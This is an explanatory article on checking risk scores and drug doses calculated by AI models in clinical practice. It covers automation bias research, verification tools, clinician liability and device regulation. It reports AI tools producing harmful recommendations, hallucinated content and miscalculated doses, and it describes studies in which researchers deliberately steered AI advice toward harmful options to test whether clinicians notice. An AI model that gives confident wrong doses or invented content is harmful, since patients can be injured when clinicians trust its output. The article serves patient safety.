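2. Patients not taking a statin whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%
3. Patients taking a statin whose score had fallen from 10% or more to below 10%
4. Patients with untreated hypertension whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more

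A hospital that discovers a fault in a language model could use the same approach, starting with untreated patients at the highest risk.

The patients already taking statins were hard to advise. A statin lowers cholesterol, which is one of the inputs, so a new score below 10% might mean they had never needed the drug or that it was working. Geddes's letter suggests telling these patients that nobody knows their correct untreated score, and letting them choose whether to continue the statin or try going without it. The new scores also used current data, so part of any rise could be due to the patient being older. To measure the effect of the fault alone, someone would have had to recalculate the old score from the old data.

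The QRISK2 error is one case and doesn't show how often calculators are wrong, but it went unnoticed for about seven years in software that thousands of doctors used. Several of the faults Krohn-Grimberghe lists in the MedCalc-Bench code are just as hard to spot. If a mismatch remains after the inputs, units, version and definitions all agree, the doctor should try a calculator from a different developer or work through the published formula by hand.

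### What double checks achieve in medication safety

Hospitals have long used double checks for high-risk drugs, in which a second nurse confirms the drug and dose before the patient receives it. Research on these checks is the closest available evidence on whether a second look prevents harm, but it is weak.

Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) reviewed the early studies and concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify double-checking medicines. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies of hospital practice and reached a similar conclusion. Only three were of good quality. One of these three showed fewer errors, according to a US government summary of the review, or two according to NursingCenter (2019).

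According to NursingCenter, only seven of the 13 studies tested whether double checks were associated with fewer errors. The other six measured how often staff carried them out. One of the good-quality studies found that two people were better than one at noticing the wrong vial. Double checks also caught more errors in weight-based doses, the kind of error closest to a miscalculated clearance, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

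In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always carried out the required double checks, but rarely did so independently. Many were "primed" checks, in which one nurse tells or shows the other what to expect. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by a single nurse. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or drugs could have influenced the result.

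A doctor who reads a model's calculation and agrees with it is doing something much like a primed check, so the result fits the argument against copying a model's inputs. It doesn't prove that independent checks would have worked better, since Westbrook and colleagues saw so few of them. Similarly, only three studies in Koyama's review distinguished independent checks from other kinds.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, agrees that high-quality studies are lacking but doesn't want hospitals to abandon the practice. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* recommends independent checks for selected situations, not for every drug. There is some evidence that they find mistakes. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites studies in community pharmacies in which double checks found errors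 in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases. About half of those errors were potentially significant, or roughly 13 to 21 per 1,000 prescriptions.

None of these studies involved a language model, and checking a vial differs from recalculating a score. The case for checking model results independently rests mainly on models' known error rates and on the reasoning that a check can miss an error if it shares the error's source. No trial has yet shown that such checks prevent strokes, bleeds or deaths.

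### Automated checks

Companies now sell software that checks AI answers automatically, such as CrossCover, which MDCalc launched in November 2026. *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes it as a layer between the clinician and the AI tool. CrossCover removes from each question any details that could identify the patient before sending it to the AI tool. Its CrossCheck feature then compares the answer with established medical evidence and looks for unsupported advice.

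A comparison with published evidence could catch an outdated formula or the wrong cutoff for rivaroxaban. It could not catch the man's old weight unless CrossCheck also had access to his record. Removing identifying details could also cause errors. One common US standard requires deleting exact dates and replacing any age over 89 with a general category. If CrossCover follows that standard, a model might be unable to tell last week's creatinine from last year's, or to calculate creatinine clearance for a 93-year-old. A hospital should ask MDCalc what the filter removes.

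Yesil points out that CrossCover adds a step to the doctor's work, that its value depends on the databases behind it, and that accurate checks don't guarantee better patient outcomes. He cites no independent test of how many wrong scores CrossCheck catches or how often it flags correct ones. Both figures matter, because doctors tend to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. MDCalc has argued on its blog that models can make serious mistakes when calculating a risk score. MDCalc profits from that claim, but studies by researchers with no product to sell support it.

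Doximity tries to prevent errors rather than catch them afterwards. It says its chat tool takes doses and scores from a fixed set of validated tools, never from the model's memory. Each tool addresses a known type of failure, such as an invented dose or improvised arithmetic. The model can still give the calculator the wrong input, as any tool-using model can. The evidence that Doximity's separate dose checker outperforms general models comes from the company's own research, as Hughes reported.

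Software could also prevent errors by getting models to ask for missing information. One framework, described in Managed Healthcare Executive, raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. If the model had asked for the man's current weight, his doctor would have avoided the mismatch. However, these rates don't show whether the models' final answers were right.

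Until independent researchers have tested these products, a doctor can treat a warning from one as a reason to look again, but still needs to do the independent check when no warning appears.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

When a doctor needs only a single familiar score, asking a model first just adds time, because checking the answer independently takes the same work as calculating the score without a model. A doctor who needs only a creatinine clearance, for example, is better off going straight to the calculator.

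Double checks can also take a lot of time. Westbrook and colleagues found that each one took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses given. Checking a score should usually be quicker, because it takes one person and a few inputs, but staff in a busy clinic would still notice the time.

Reading the inputs again can take less time per error caught than copying the model's inputs, even though each check takes longer. In the earlier example of a clinic with 100 scores and 5 errors, suppose a check takes two minutes if staff read the inputs again and one minute if they copy them. Reading them again takes 200 minutes and catches 4.5 errors, or about 44 minutes per error. Copying takes 100 minutes and catches 1.8, or about 56 minutes per error. If one in five errors would have changed a patient's treatment, the full check takes a little under four hours for each such error it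 catches. That time seems justified to prevent a wrong anticoagulant dose, but not to tidy up an audit.

The model can still save time on work that the check doesn't repeat. It can suggest a calculator the doctor hadn't thought of, search a long record for an old stroke, or draft the letter to the patient. If the model points to the right page, the doctor can confirm an old stroke in seconds, but finding one the model missed would take a wider search.

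Reversing the order may be even more useful. The doctor calculates the score with a validated calculator, and the model then searches the record for anything the doctor overlooked. In the Berlin study, an extraction pipeline found several patients whom their physicians had wrongly scored below the treatment threshold. Roeschl and colleagues did not test this order, so how much time it would take is unknown. But it keeps the two calculations separate, and a mistake by the model would lead the doctor to recheck the record rather than give the patient the wrong dose.

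## How often clinicians catch a wrong number

A busy doctor may check whether the model's answer makes sense without recalculating it. This is a weak safeguard because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning.

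The bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The 78-year-old man's doctor would make an error of commission by prescribing 20 mg of rivaroxaban because a chatbot had calculated his clearance from an old weight. If the chatbot left ibuprofen out of the man's bleeding score and the doctor never asked about painkillers, that would be an error of omission.

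### Why a wrong score looks right

If a model wrongly counts the man's treated hypertension, his HAS-BLED score comes out as 3 instead of 2. Plenty of men his age score 3, so his doctor would probably accept either number.

Checking whether a result looks plausible can rule out only values that no such patient could have. A doctor would catch a creatinine clearance of 0.55 mL/min this way, but not one of 56.4 that should have been 48.5, since both are ordinary values for a man of 78. Recalculating the result gives the doctor a number to compare with the model's, so it can reveal a difference of a single point.

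### Experiments with wrong advice

Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In the study, 225 physicians received written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or stroke, with AI advice attached. They made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the advice was deliberately steered toward a harmful option, compared with 2.0% when the advice was aligned. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation.

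The last figure probably understates how many physicians had doubts, because a doctor can reject bad advice without suspecting tampering, and about half of the targeted decisions were not harmful. The 49.4% is not an estimate of how often doctors would accept a miscalculated score. Someone who deliberately steers advice can choose a wrong option that looks reasonable, whereas a misread weight or a dropped factor can produce any number, including an absurd one.

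A randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 also used planted errors. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with clinically significant mistakes. Ashoo reports results of 90% for the first group and 76% for the second.

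The scores measure the quality of the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, so the 14-point gap doesn't show what share of the errors they missed. It may also understate how much the wrong suggestions lowered the scores of physicians who read them. If the mistakes affected only the 70% who consulted ChatGPT, the average loss among them was about 20 points.

Ashoo also reports a more direct measure of detection, from a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Junior clinicians looked for hallucinations, or made-up content, in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

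A wrong score may be easier or harder to notice than a false statement. If staff at the clinic in the earlier example noticed both at the same rate, they would catch 0.8 of the five wrong scores in every 100 by reading, compared with the 4.5 they caught by recalculating with inputs from the record.

### When the answer has a citation

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a search tool that attaches sources to its answers, as many clinical tools do. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

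Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
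| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so wrong answers with convincing sources may have come up on harder questions, where the physicians were already less sure of themselves.

A supporting citation is even less reassuring for a calculated score. A reference cited for a HAS-BLED score of 3 may list all nine items correctly, but it can't show whether the patient's blood pressure meets the score's definition of hypertension.

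### Harmful advice in real clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where staff could request advice from GPT-4o inside the record system. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%).

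The reviewers judged that clinicians had fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of these visits, partly adopted it in 42, and not acted on it in the other 48. Clinicians therefore adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 58% of the visits, although follow-up found no patient who came to harm. The reviewers had to infer adoption from the notes, and some clinicians may have planned the same treatment anyway.

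In 118 visits, the tool's advice also helped to reduce a risk to the patient that was present in the clinician's first notes. Skipping checks on individual results is still unsafe, because a clinician cannot tell from the overall balance of benefits and harms whether a particular dose is harmful.

### Older studies of wrong decision support

Automation bias affected clinicians before they had chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS categories, which grade how suspicious a finding is. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

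| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not predict how radiologists would perform with a real product, because the researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 wrong in 40 is a high error rate for a product in use.

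In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice lowered the physicians' accuracy under either label. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow confident advice.

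### The missing experiment

All these studies concern diagnoses, treatment choices, images or written information. None gave clinicians a miscalculated stroke score, clearance or dose and counted how many noticed, and no such experiment seems to have been published. The mammogram study comes closest because each suggestion was a single category on a scale, but radiologists choose that category by judgment and have no formula for checking it. In Kenya, only six of the 115 harmful recommendations involved an incorrect or unsafe dose, too few to show how often clinicians catch dosing errors.

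Clinicians might catch wrong scores more often than wrong diagnoses, since anyone with the inputs can recalculate a score in a minute or two. They might also catch them less often, because a wrong total may give no sign of the error, whereas a wrong diagnosis comes with symptoms that don't fit. Until someone tests this directly, detection rates from other tasks justify caution but should not be treated as the rate for scores.

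### Answering before looking

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, reviews research which found that asking people to decide before they see a machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. The finding is the reason for working out a score before opening the model's answer.

Deciding first does not remove the bias. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians wrote down an answer before they saw CORA's, but they still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right and CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it doesn't show how much the order helped. A recalculated score should be easier to defend than an opinion, because the physician can point to the weight and creatinine behind it.

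The doctor should also keep the result out of the chat. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, warn that what a clinician tells a model can make its answer better or worse.

### Visible inputs and explanations

A written explanation often makes a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

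Correct explanations may not help beginners. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A list of inputs with their dates, units and sources makes checking easy, but a paragraph about why reduced clearance matters gives the doctor nothing to check. For example, a doctor who reads "weight 72 kg, clinic letter, two years ago" can quickly see that the weight may be out of date.

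This argument is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it on clinical scores. Visible working can also increase trust without making that trust more accurate. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), when physicians preferred a model's visible reasoning, they ranked its final answer first 57.7% of the time. They still trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some right ones.

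### Training and warnings

Physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial were still vulnerable to automation bias after 20 hours of AI training, so a hospital should not count on such training to protect its patients. Ashoo concludes from the trial that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't show that, because every participant had been trained.

Warnings have better evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to work through six cases with or without warnings. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in its recommendations for three of the cases. The warned group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a colored traffic light for each case. Each rating was the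 average of three other language models' judgments.

The warned group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could therefore be barely noticeable or nearly twice the estimate. Because the physicians got both kinds of warning together, it is impossible to tell which one helped. The traffic light could also give false reassurance if all the models misread the same outdated weight.

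The main drawback of warnings is false alarms. Suppose a warning flags four of the clinic's five wrong scores, and also 10% of the 95 correct ones. Staff would see an average of 13.5 warnings for every 100 scores, and about seven in ten would be false. A test of six cases or sixteen questions can't show whether a doctor would still look into the warnings at the end of a long shift.

Software could also require doctors to re-enter the inputs before it shows the model's result. There seems to be no trial of this for clinical scores. It should work much like having doctors answer first, provided that they take the values from the record and not from the model's reply. Like nurses' double checks, it takes time, and staff who resent a slow step tend to look for ways around it.

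### When AI advice improves decisions

Clinicians with AI assistance often do better than clinicians without it. *AI Consilium* cites 2026 meta-analyses in which language models improved several measures of diagnosis on average. The effects varied widely between models and types of case, and publication bias may have inflated them.

The gains can also be small even with a strong model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomized trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. Physicians with access spent 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* cites a later trial of patient management in which physicians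 with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

The best evidence that clinicians sometimes catch bad advice comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex cases of a type on which an AI system performed poorly. Physicians who saw its recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the advice. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment in 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

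These specialists were making decisions in their own field and knew enough to improve on poor advice. Such knowledge is less help with a wrong clearance, because even long experience with sepsis can't tell a clinician that the model used the patient's weight from last year.

Whether advice helps also depends on how well the doctor would do without it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were wrong and CORA was right in 171 decisions, and the reverse was true in 48, so CORA's advice had more chances to help than to harm. Physicians adopted CORA's correct answer in 64.3% of the first group and gave up their own correct answer in 35.4% of the second. The table applies these two rates to 100 hypothetical scores from a model that gets 90 right, assuming the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's.

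| | Doctor using a validated calculator | Doctor relying on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the model's answer | 98 | 70 |
| Errors the doctor corrects after seeing it | 1.2 | 17.4 |
| Correct scores the doctor gives up | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Right in the end | 95.7 | 84.9 |

The model improves the accuracy of doctors who rely on memory but reduces it for those who use a calculator. The real reduction should be smaller, because a doctor who has just calculated a score would probably defend it better than the dermatologists defended their answers. Even with the model's help, doctors who rely on memory are still much less accurate than the calculator alone.

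Doctors can also be too suspicious. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (2026) that physicians don't know what to do with an algorithm's output when it conflicts with their own judgment, even when the algorithm is right. That conflict can be hard to resolve when it concerns a diagnosis, but a doctor who disagrees with a score can usually trace the difference to one input or definition and doesn't have to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment.

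### Loss of skill

Regular use of these tools may also weaken the skills doctors need to catch errors. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, warn that learners risk acquiring shallower knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office-type work in which people given such help felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Some doctors share this worry, including a respondent to the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* who wrote that AI makes emergency physicians lazy and less skilled. Such comments are opinions and do not measure any loss of skill.

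Doctors have long used websites and apps to calculate clinical scores, so losing the ability to do the arithmetic by hand matters little. Knowing how each score defines its criteria matters more, and many physicians already get these definitions wrong. A doctor who fills in a calculator has to decide whether treated hypertension counts, while one who receives a finished total may not think about it for months. Trainees can retain this knowledge by scoring patients themselves before they read the model's answer.

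## Who is responsible when the numbers disagree

Suppose the 78-year-old man's doctor accepts the clearance that a model calculated from his old weight and prescribes 20 mg of rivaroxaban instead of 15 mg. Three months later, the man has a serious stomach bleed.

A licensing board can discipline the doctor, a civil court can award the patient compensation, and a device regulator can act against the product. Each applies its own test, so a developer could comply with every device rule and still owe compensation. The law also differs between countries and between US states.

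### What professional regulators expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the US boards that license doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who rejects a recommendation also needs a reason, which should generally be that following it would have meant substandard care.

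The model's output is therefore not an adequate reason for prescribing 20 mg. The policy makes some allowance for tools too complex for anyone to explain step by step, but the doctor must still explain why following or ignoring the result was good care. The doctor hardly needs that allowance for a rivaroxaban dose, which can be justified from the man's weight, his creatinine and the drug label without knowing how the model works.

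A doctor who is "ultimately responsible" can still share responsibility with others. State boards have power over doctors but not software, so a policy written for them concentrates on the doctor. Under the same policy, hospitals that choose AI tools should train their doctors, show them performance reports and review the tools regularly. *Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in a journal of medical regulation, argues that boards will have to investigate the data and the program as well as the doctor's part in the harm.

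The policy is nonbinding, but JD Supra points out that the federation represents 71 boards, and some have adopted its approach. The New Mexico Medical Board (2025), for example, continues to hold doctors responsible for the care they provide, including care that involves AI. FSMB (2026) has since set up a workgroup to draft recommendations, emphasizing tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision.

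Regulators elsewhere have similar rules. Britain's General Medical Council applies its ordinary standards to decisions made with AI and holds doctors responsible for the prescriptions they sign. Ahpra, which registers health professionals in Australia, requires them to apply human judgment to AI output, even if the product has regulatory approval.

### The standard of care

To win a negligence claim, the man has to prove that someone owed him a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused his injury. His doctor owed him a duty. In the United States, the standard is broadly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same situation, and expert witnesses usually explain what that is. Under the *Bolam* test in England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, unless the court finds that practice illogical.

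In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the *Bolam* test still applies to clinical negligence. The taskforce's statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on other technologies, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

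If many doctors stopped checking, a defendant could argue under *Bolam* that accepting a model's dose unchecked was normal practice. A court could still reject that practice as illogical, since recalculating a clearance takes a few minutes and the wrong dose can kill. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce's warning that professionals could also be liable for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

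Before prescribing rivaroxaban for atrial fibrillation, a careful doctor estimates creatinine clearance from a current weight, no matter who or what suggested the dose. The man's case therefore does not depend on any new duty to check chatbots. Doctors may depart from a drug label for a good reason, so the label is not the legal standard. But this doctor had no reason to depart from it and did not know that 20 mg was the wrong dose.

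### Whether the extra 5 mg caused the bleed

Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness, because rivaroxaban can cause bleeding at the correct dose too. Suppose that in a year, 4 in 100 men like him have a serious bleed on 15 mg and 5 in 100 have one on 20 mg. (These figures are made up.) Four of the five bleeds on the higher dose would have happened anyway, so the chance that the extra 5 mg caused his bleed is:

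(5 − 4) ÷ 5 = 20%

Courts usually require a claimant to show that the mistake more likely than not caused the harm. On this calculation, he could show that only if the higher dose more than doubled the risk. This assumes he is an average patient, so other evidence could help him, such as an unusually high drug level when he was bleeding. He could also argue that the extra dose made the bleed worse.

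If the patient was still taking ibuprofen, the defense could blame the ibuprofen for the bleed. But if the doctor never asked about painkillers, the patient's ibuprofen use would be evidence of a second mistake.

English law has an exception to the usual rule on causation. Mishcon de Reya explains that when several parties at fault each contribute to a single harm, and no one contribution was necessary or sufficient, it may be enough that a party "materially contributed to the damage". The taskforce saw no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. The exception doesn't fit the man's case well, because the other cause was the 15 mg he should have been taking anyway. But English courts have sometimes applied the principle where a negligent cause combined with an innocent one, so he could still try the argument.

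### Five versions of the case

The table shows how the likely positions change with the facts. It assumes that the man can prove causation.

| What happened | Doctor | Pharmacist | Hospital | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked the 20 mg dose | Probably negligent | Shares the blame if they could see his weight and creatinine | Liable for its employees' negligence | Possibly liable, depending on the product and country |
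| The doctor's check supported 15 mg, but the doctor prescribed 20 mg | Very hard to defend | At fault if they knew of the mismatch and did not question it | Liable for its employees' negligence | Can argue that the doctor's decision caused the dose |
| The doctor's calculator was faulty and also supported 20 mg | Good defense | Good defense if they reasonably relied on the same calculator | At fault if it supplied the calculator without testing it | Hard to show that the model made a difference |
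| The hospital required staff to use the model | Still responsible for the prescription, but with a better defense | Same as the doctor | At fault if it chose, set up or monitored the tool badly | May face claims from the patient and the hospital |
| The model correctly gave 15 mg, but the doctor prescribed 20 mg | Probably negligent without a good reason | Should have questioned the dose if they could see the values | Liable for its employees' negligence | Not liable |

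When nobody checks, the pharmacist's responsibility depends on access to the record. A hospital pharmacist can usually look up the man's weight and creatinine, but a pharmacist in a local shop often can't. Courts can divide liability between the doctor and the pharmacist. In *Prendergast v Sam & Dee*, an English case from the 1980s, a pharmacist misread a doctor's poor handwriting and dispensed a diabetes drug instead of an antibiotic. The court assigned 75% of the liability to the pharmacist and 25% to the doctor.

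A developer's liability depends on what it sells. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm that occurs later. When a product is sold to doctors for treatment questions, a wrong dose is easy to foresee, so that defense would be much weaker for a clinical tool than for a general chatbot.

If the doctor had worked out the correct clearance of 48.5 mL/min and still prescribed 20 mg, a court would want a clinical reason. A pharmacist who also got 48.5 should call the doctor and, if the doctor dismisses the concern without a good reason, refuse to supply the dose or ask a senior colleague.

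Suppose the doctor correctly enters 62 kg, but the faulty calculator uses the man's ideal weight of 66 kg instead, without showing the change. It returns 51.7 mL/min, which also supports 20 mg. The doctor took reasonable care and had no obvious way to discover the fault. A working calculator would have returned 48.5 mL/min, and the doctor would have prescribed 15 mg, so the calculator's developer is the clearest target for a claim. The model's error made little difference, because the calculator alone would have led to the same dose. If the hospital supplied the calculator, testing it on one case with a known answer might have exposed the fault.

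The hospital's responsibility is greatest when it imposes the tool. Suppose it adds a dosing assistant to the record system. The assistant fills in "20 mg" without showing the patient's weight it used, and the hospital gives doctors no time to recalculate. The doctor still signs the prescription, but the hospital is responsible for choosing the product, hiding the input and setting the workload.

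English law may make a hospital liable even if it was not careless. The taskforce concluded that AI is not a legal person, so a hospital can't be liable for a model's "negligence" as it can for an employee's. But hospitals can't pass their duty to treat patients safely on to anyone else. Mishcon de Reya reports that a hospital is therefore likely to be liable if AI causes the kind of harm this duty requires it to prevent, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the AI. Clyde & Co confirms that the duty applies to the public hospital trusts of the National Health Service (NHS). The NHS also generally pays compensation for its employees' mistakes, so a doctor it employs has more reason to worry about action by the medical regulator than about having to pay compensation.

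In the last version, the model used the right weight and recommended 15 mg, but the doctor mistook the eGFR of 69 on the laboratory report for creatinine clearance and changed the dose to 20 mg. The model's answer now helps the patient's lawyer, because it shows that the doctor had the correct dose on screen. This does not mean the doctor should have followed the model automatically, because checking which kidney estimate the label requires would have shown which dose was correct.

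### How potential jurors judge AI advice

Few AI cases of any kind had reached the courts by July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Experiments with members of the public give some idea of how US juries might react.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 1,334 US adults a short account of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They varied the details about AI and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

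| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| It also missed the bleed, but is wrong on only 1% of the scans it calls clear | 34.0% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |
| It found the bleed, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were much more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had been correct. A doctor who overrides a model's correct dose of 15 mg could face the same reaction. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave little protection, since blame fell only from 56.3% to 50.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Information about the AI's error rate had a large effect, though a smaller one for lung cancer, so a lawyer for either side would want to present it.

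In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose patient was harmed after the physician accepted or rejected an AI system's drug dose recommendation. Physicians who accepted a recommendation for standard care were blamed less than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting it did not similarly reduce blame. A doctor who rejects a model's recommendation of 20 mg and prescribes the label dose of 15 mg therefore has reason to worry about being blamed if the patient then has a stroke.

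Participants in both studies read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the evidence. Neither study described a doctor who had recalculated the result, so we do not know how much credit jurors would give a doctor for doing so.

### When the software is a medical device

US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the four criteria that the software must meet:

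1. It does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns, such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A rivaroxaban tool can meet the first two criteria, because a single creatinine result counts as medical information. The third is less clear because the tool gives one specific dose. But the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples of software that can qualify as a non-device is a tool that recommends how to use a drug in line with the current label.

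The fourth criterion matters most for checking. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the algorithm and how they validated it in plain language, and flag missing or unexpected values. It classes one mammogram follow-up tool as a device partly because the tool does not adequately show which information it used. By the same reasoning, a tool that returns only "20 mg" would probably fail the criterion, but would have a better chance of passing if it also showed the dated inputs, the equation and the section of the label.

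Software can meet this criterion if doctors are able to review the basis for its recommendations, even if they don't do so. The FDA warns that automation bias increases when someone has to act urgently. It also considers the user unlikely to have time for a review in these cases, so it treats software for time-critical decisions as a device.

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the revision moved the limit on time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth but left the overall approach unchanged. The FDA has still not defined "time-critical", but its examples suggest that a tool estimating long-term stroke risk could go unregulated, while a sepsis alarm could not.

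The criteria depend on the software's intended use, so general chatbots are hard to classify. Doctors may use one for dosing every day even though its developer does not offer it for that purpose. Software that advises patients directly counts as a device, but the guidance focuses on tools for professionals, including pharmacists.

European Union rules have no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is usually in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. The same dosing tool could therefore be exempt in the United States but need certification in the EU. In the EU too, the developer's stated purpose helps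 determine whether software is regulated as a medical device.

In Britain, the MHRA generally treats software that calculates doses as a medical device. It is more likely to exempt software that only gives information to a professional, unless the software does a calculation and the professional never looks at the underlying data.

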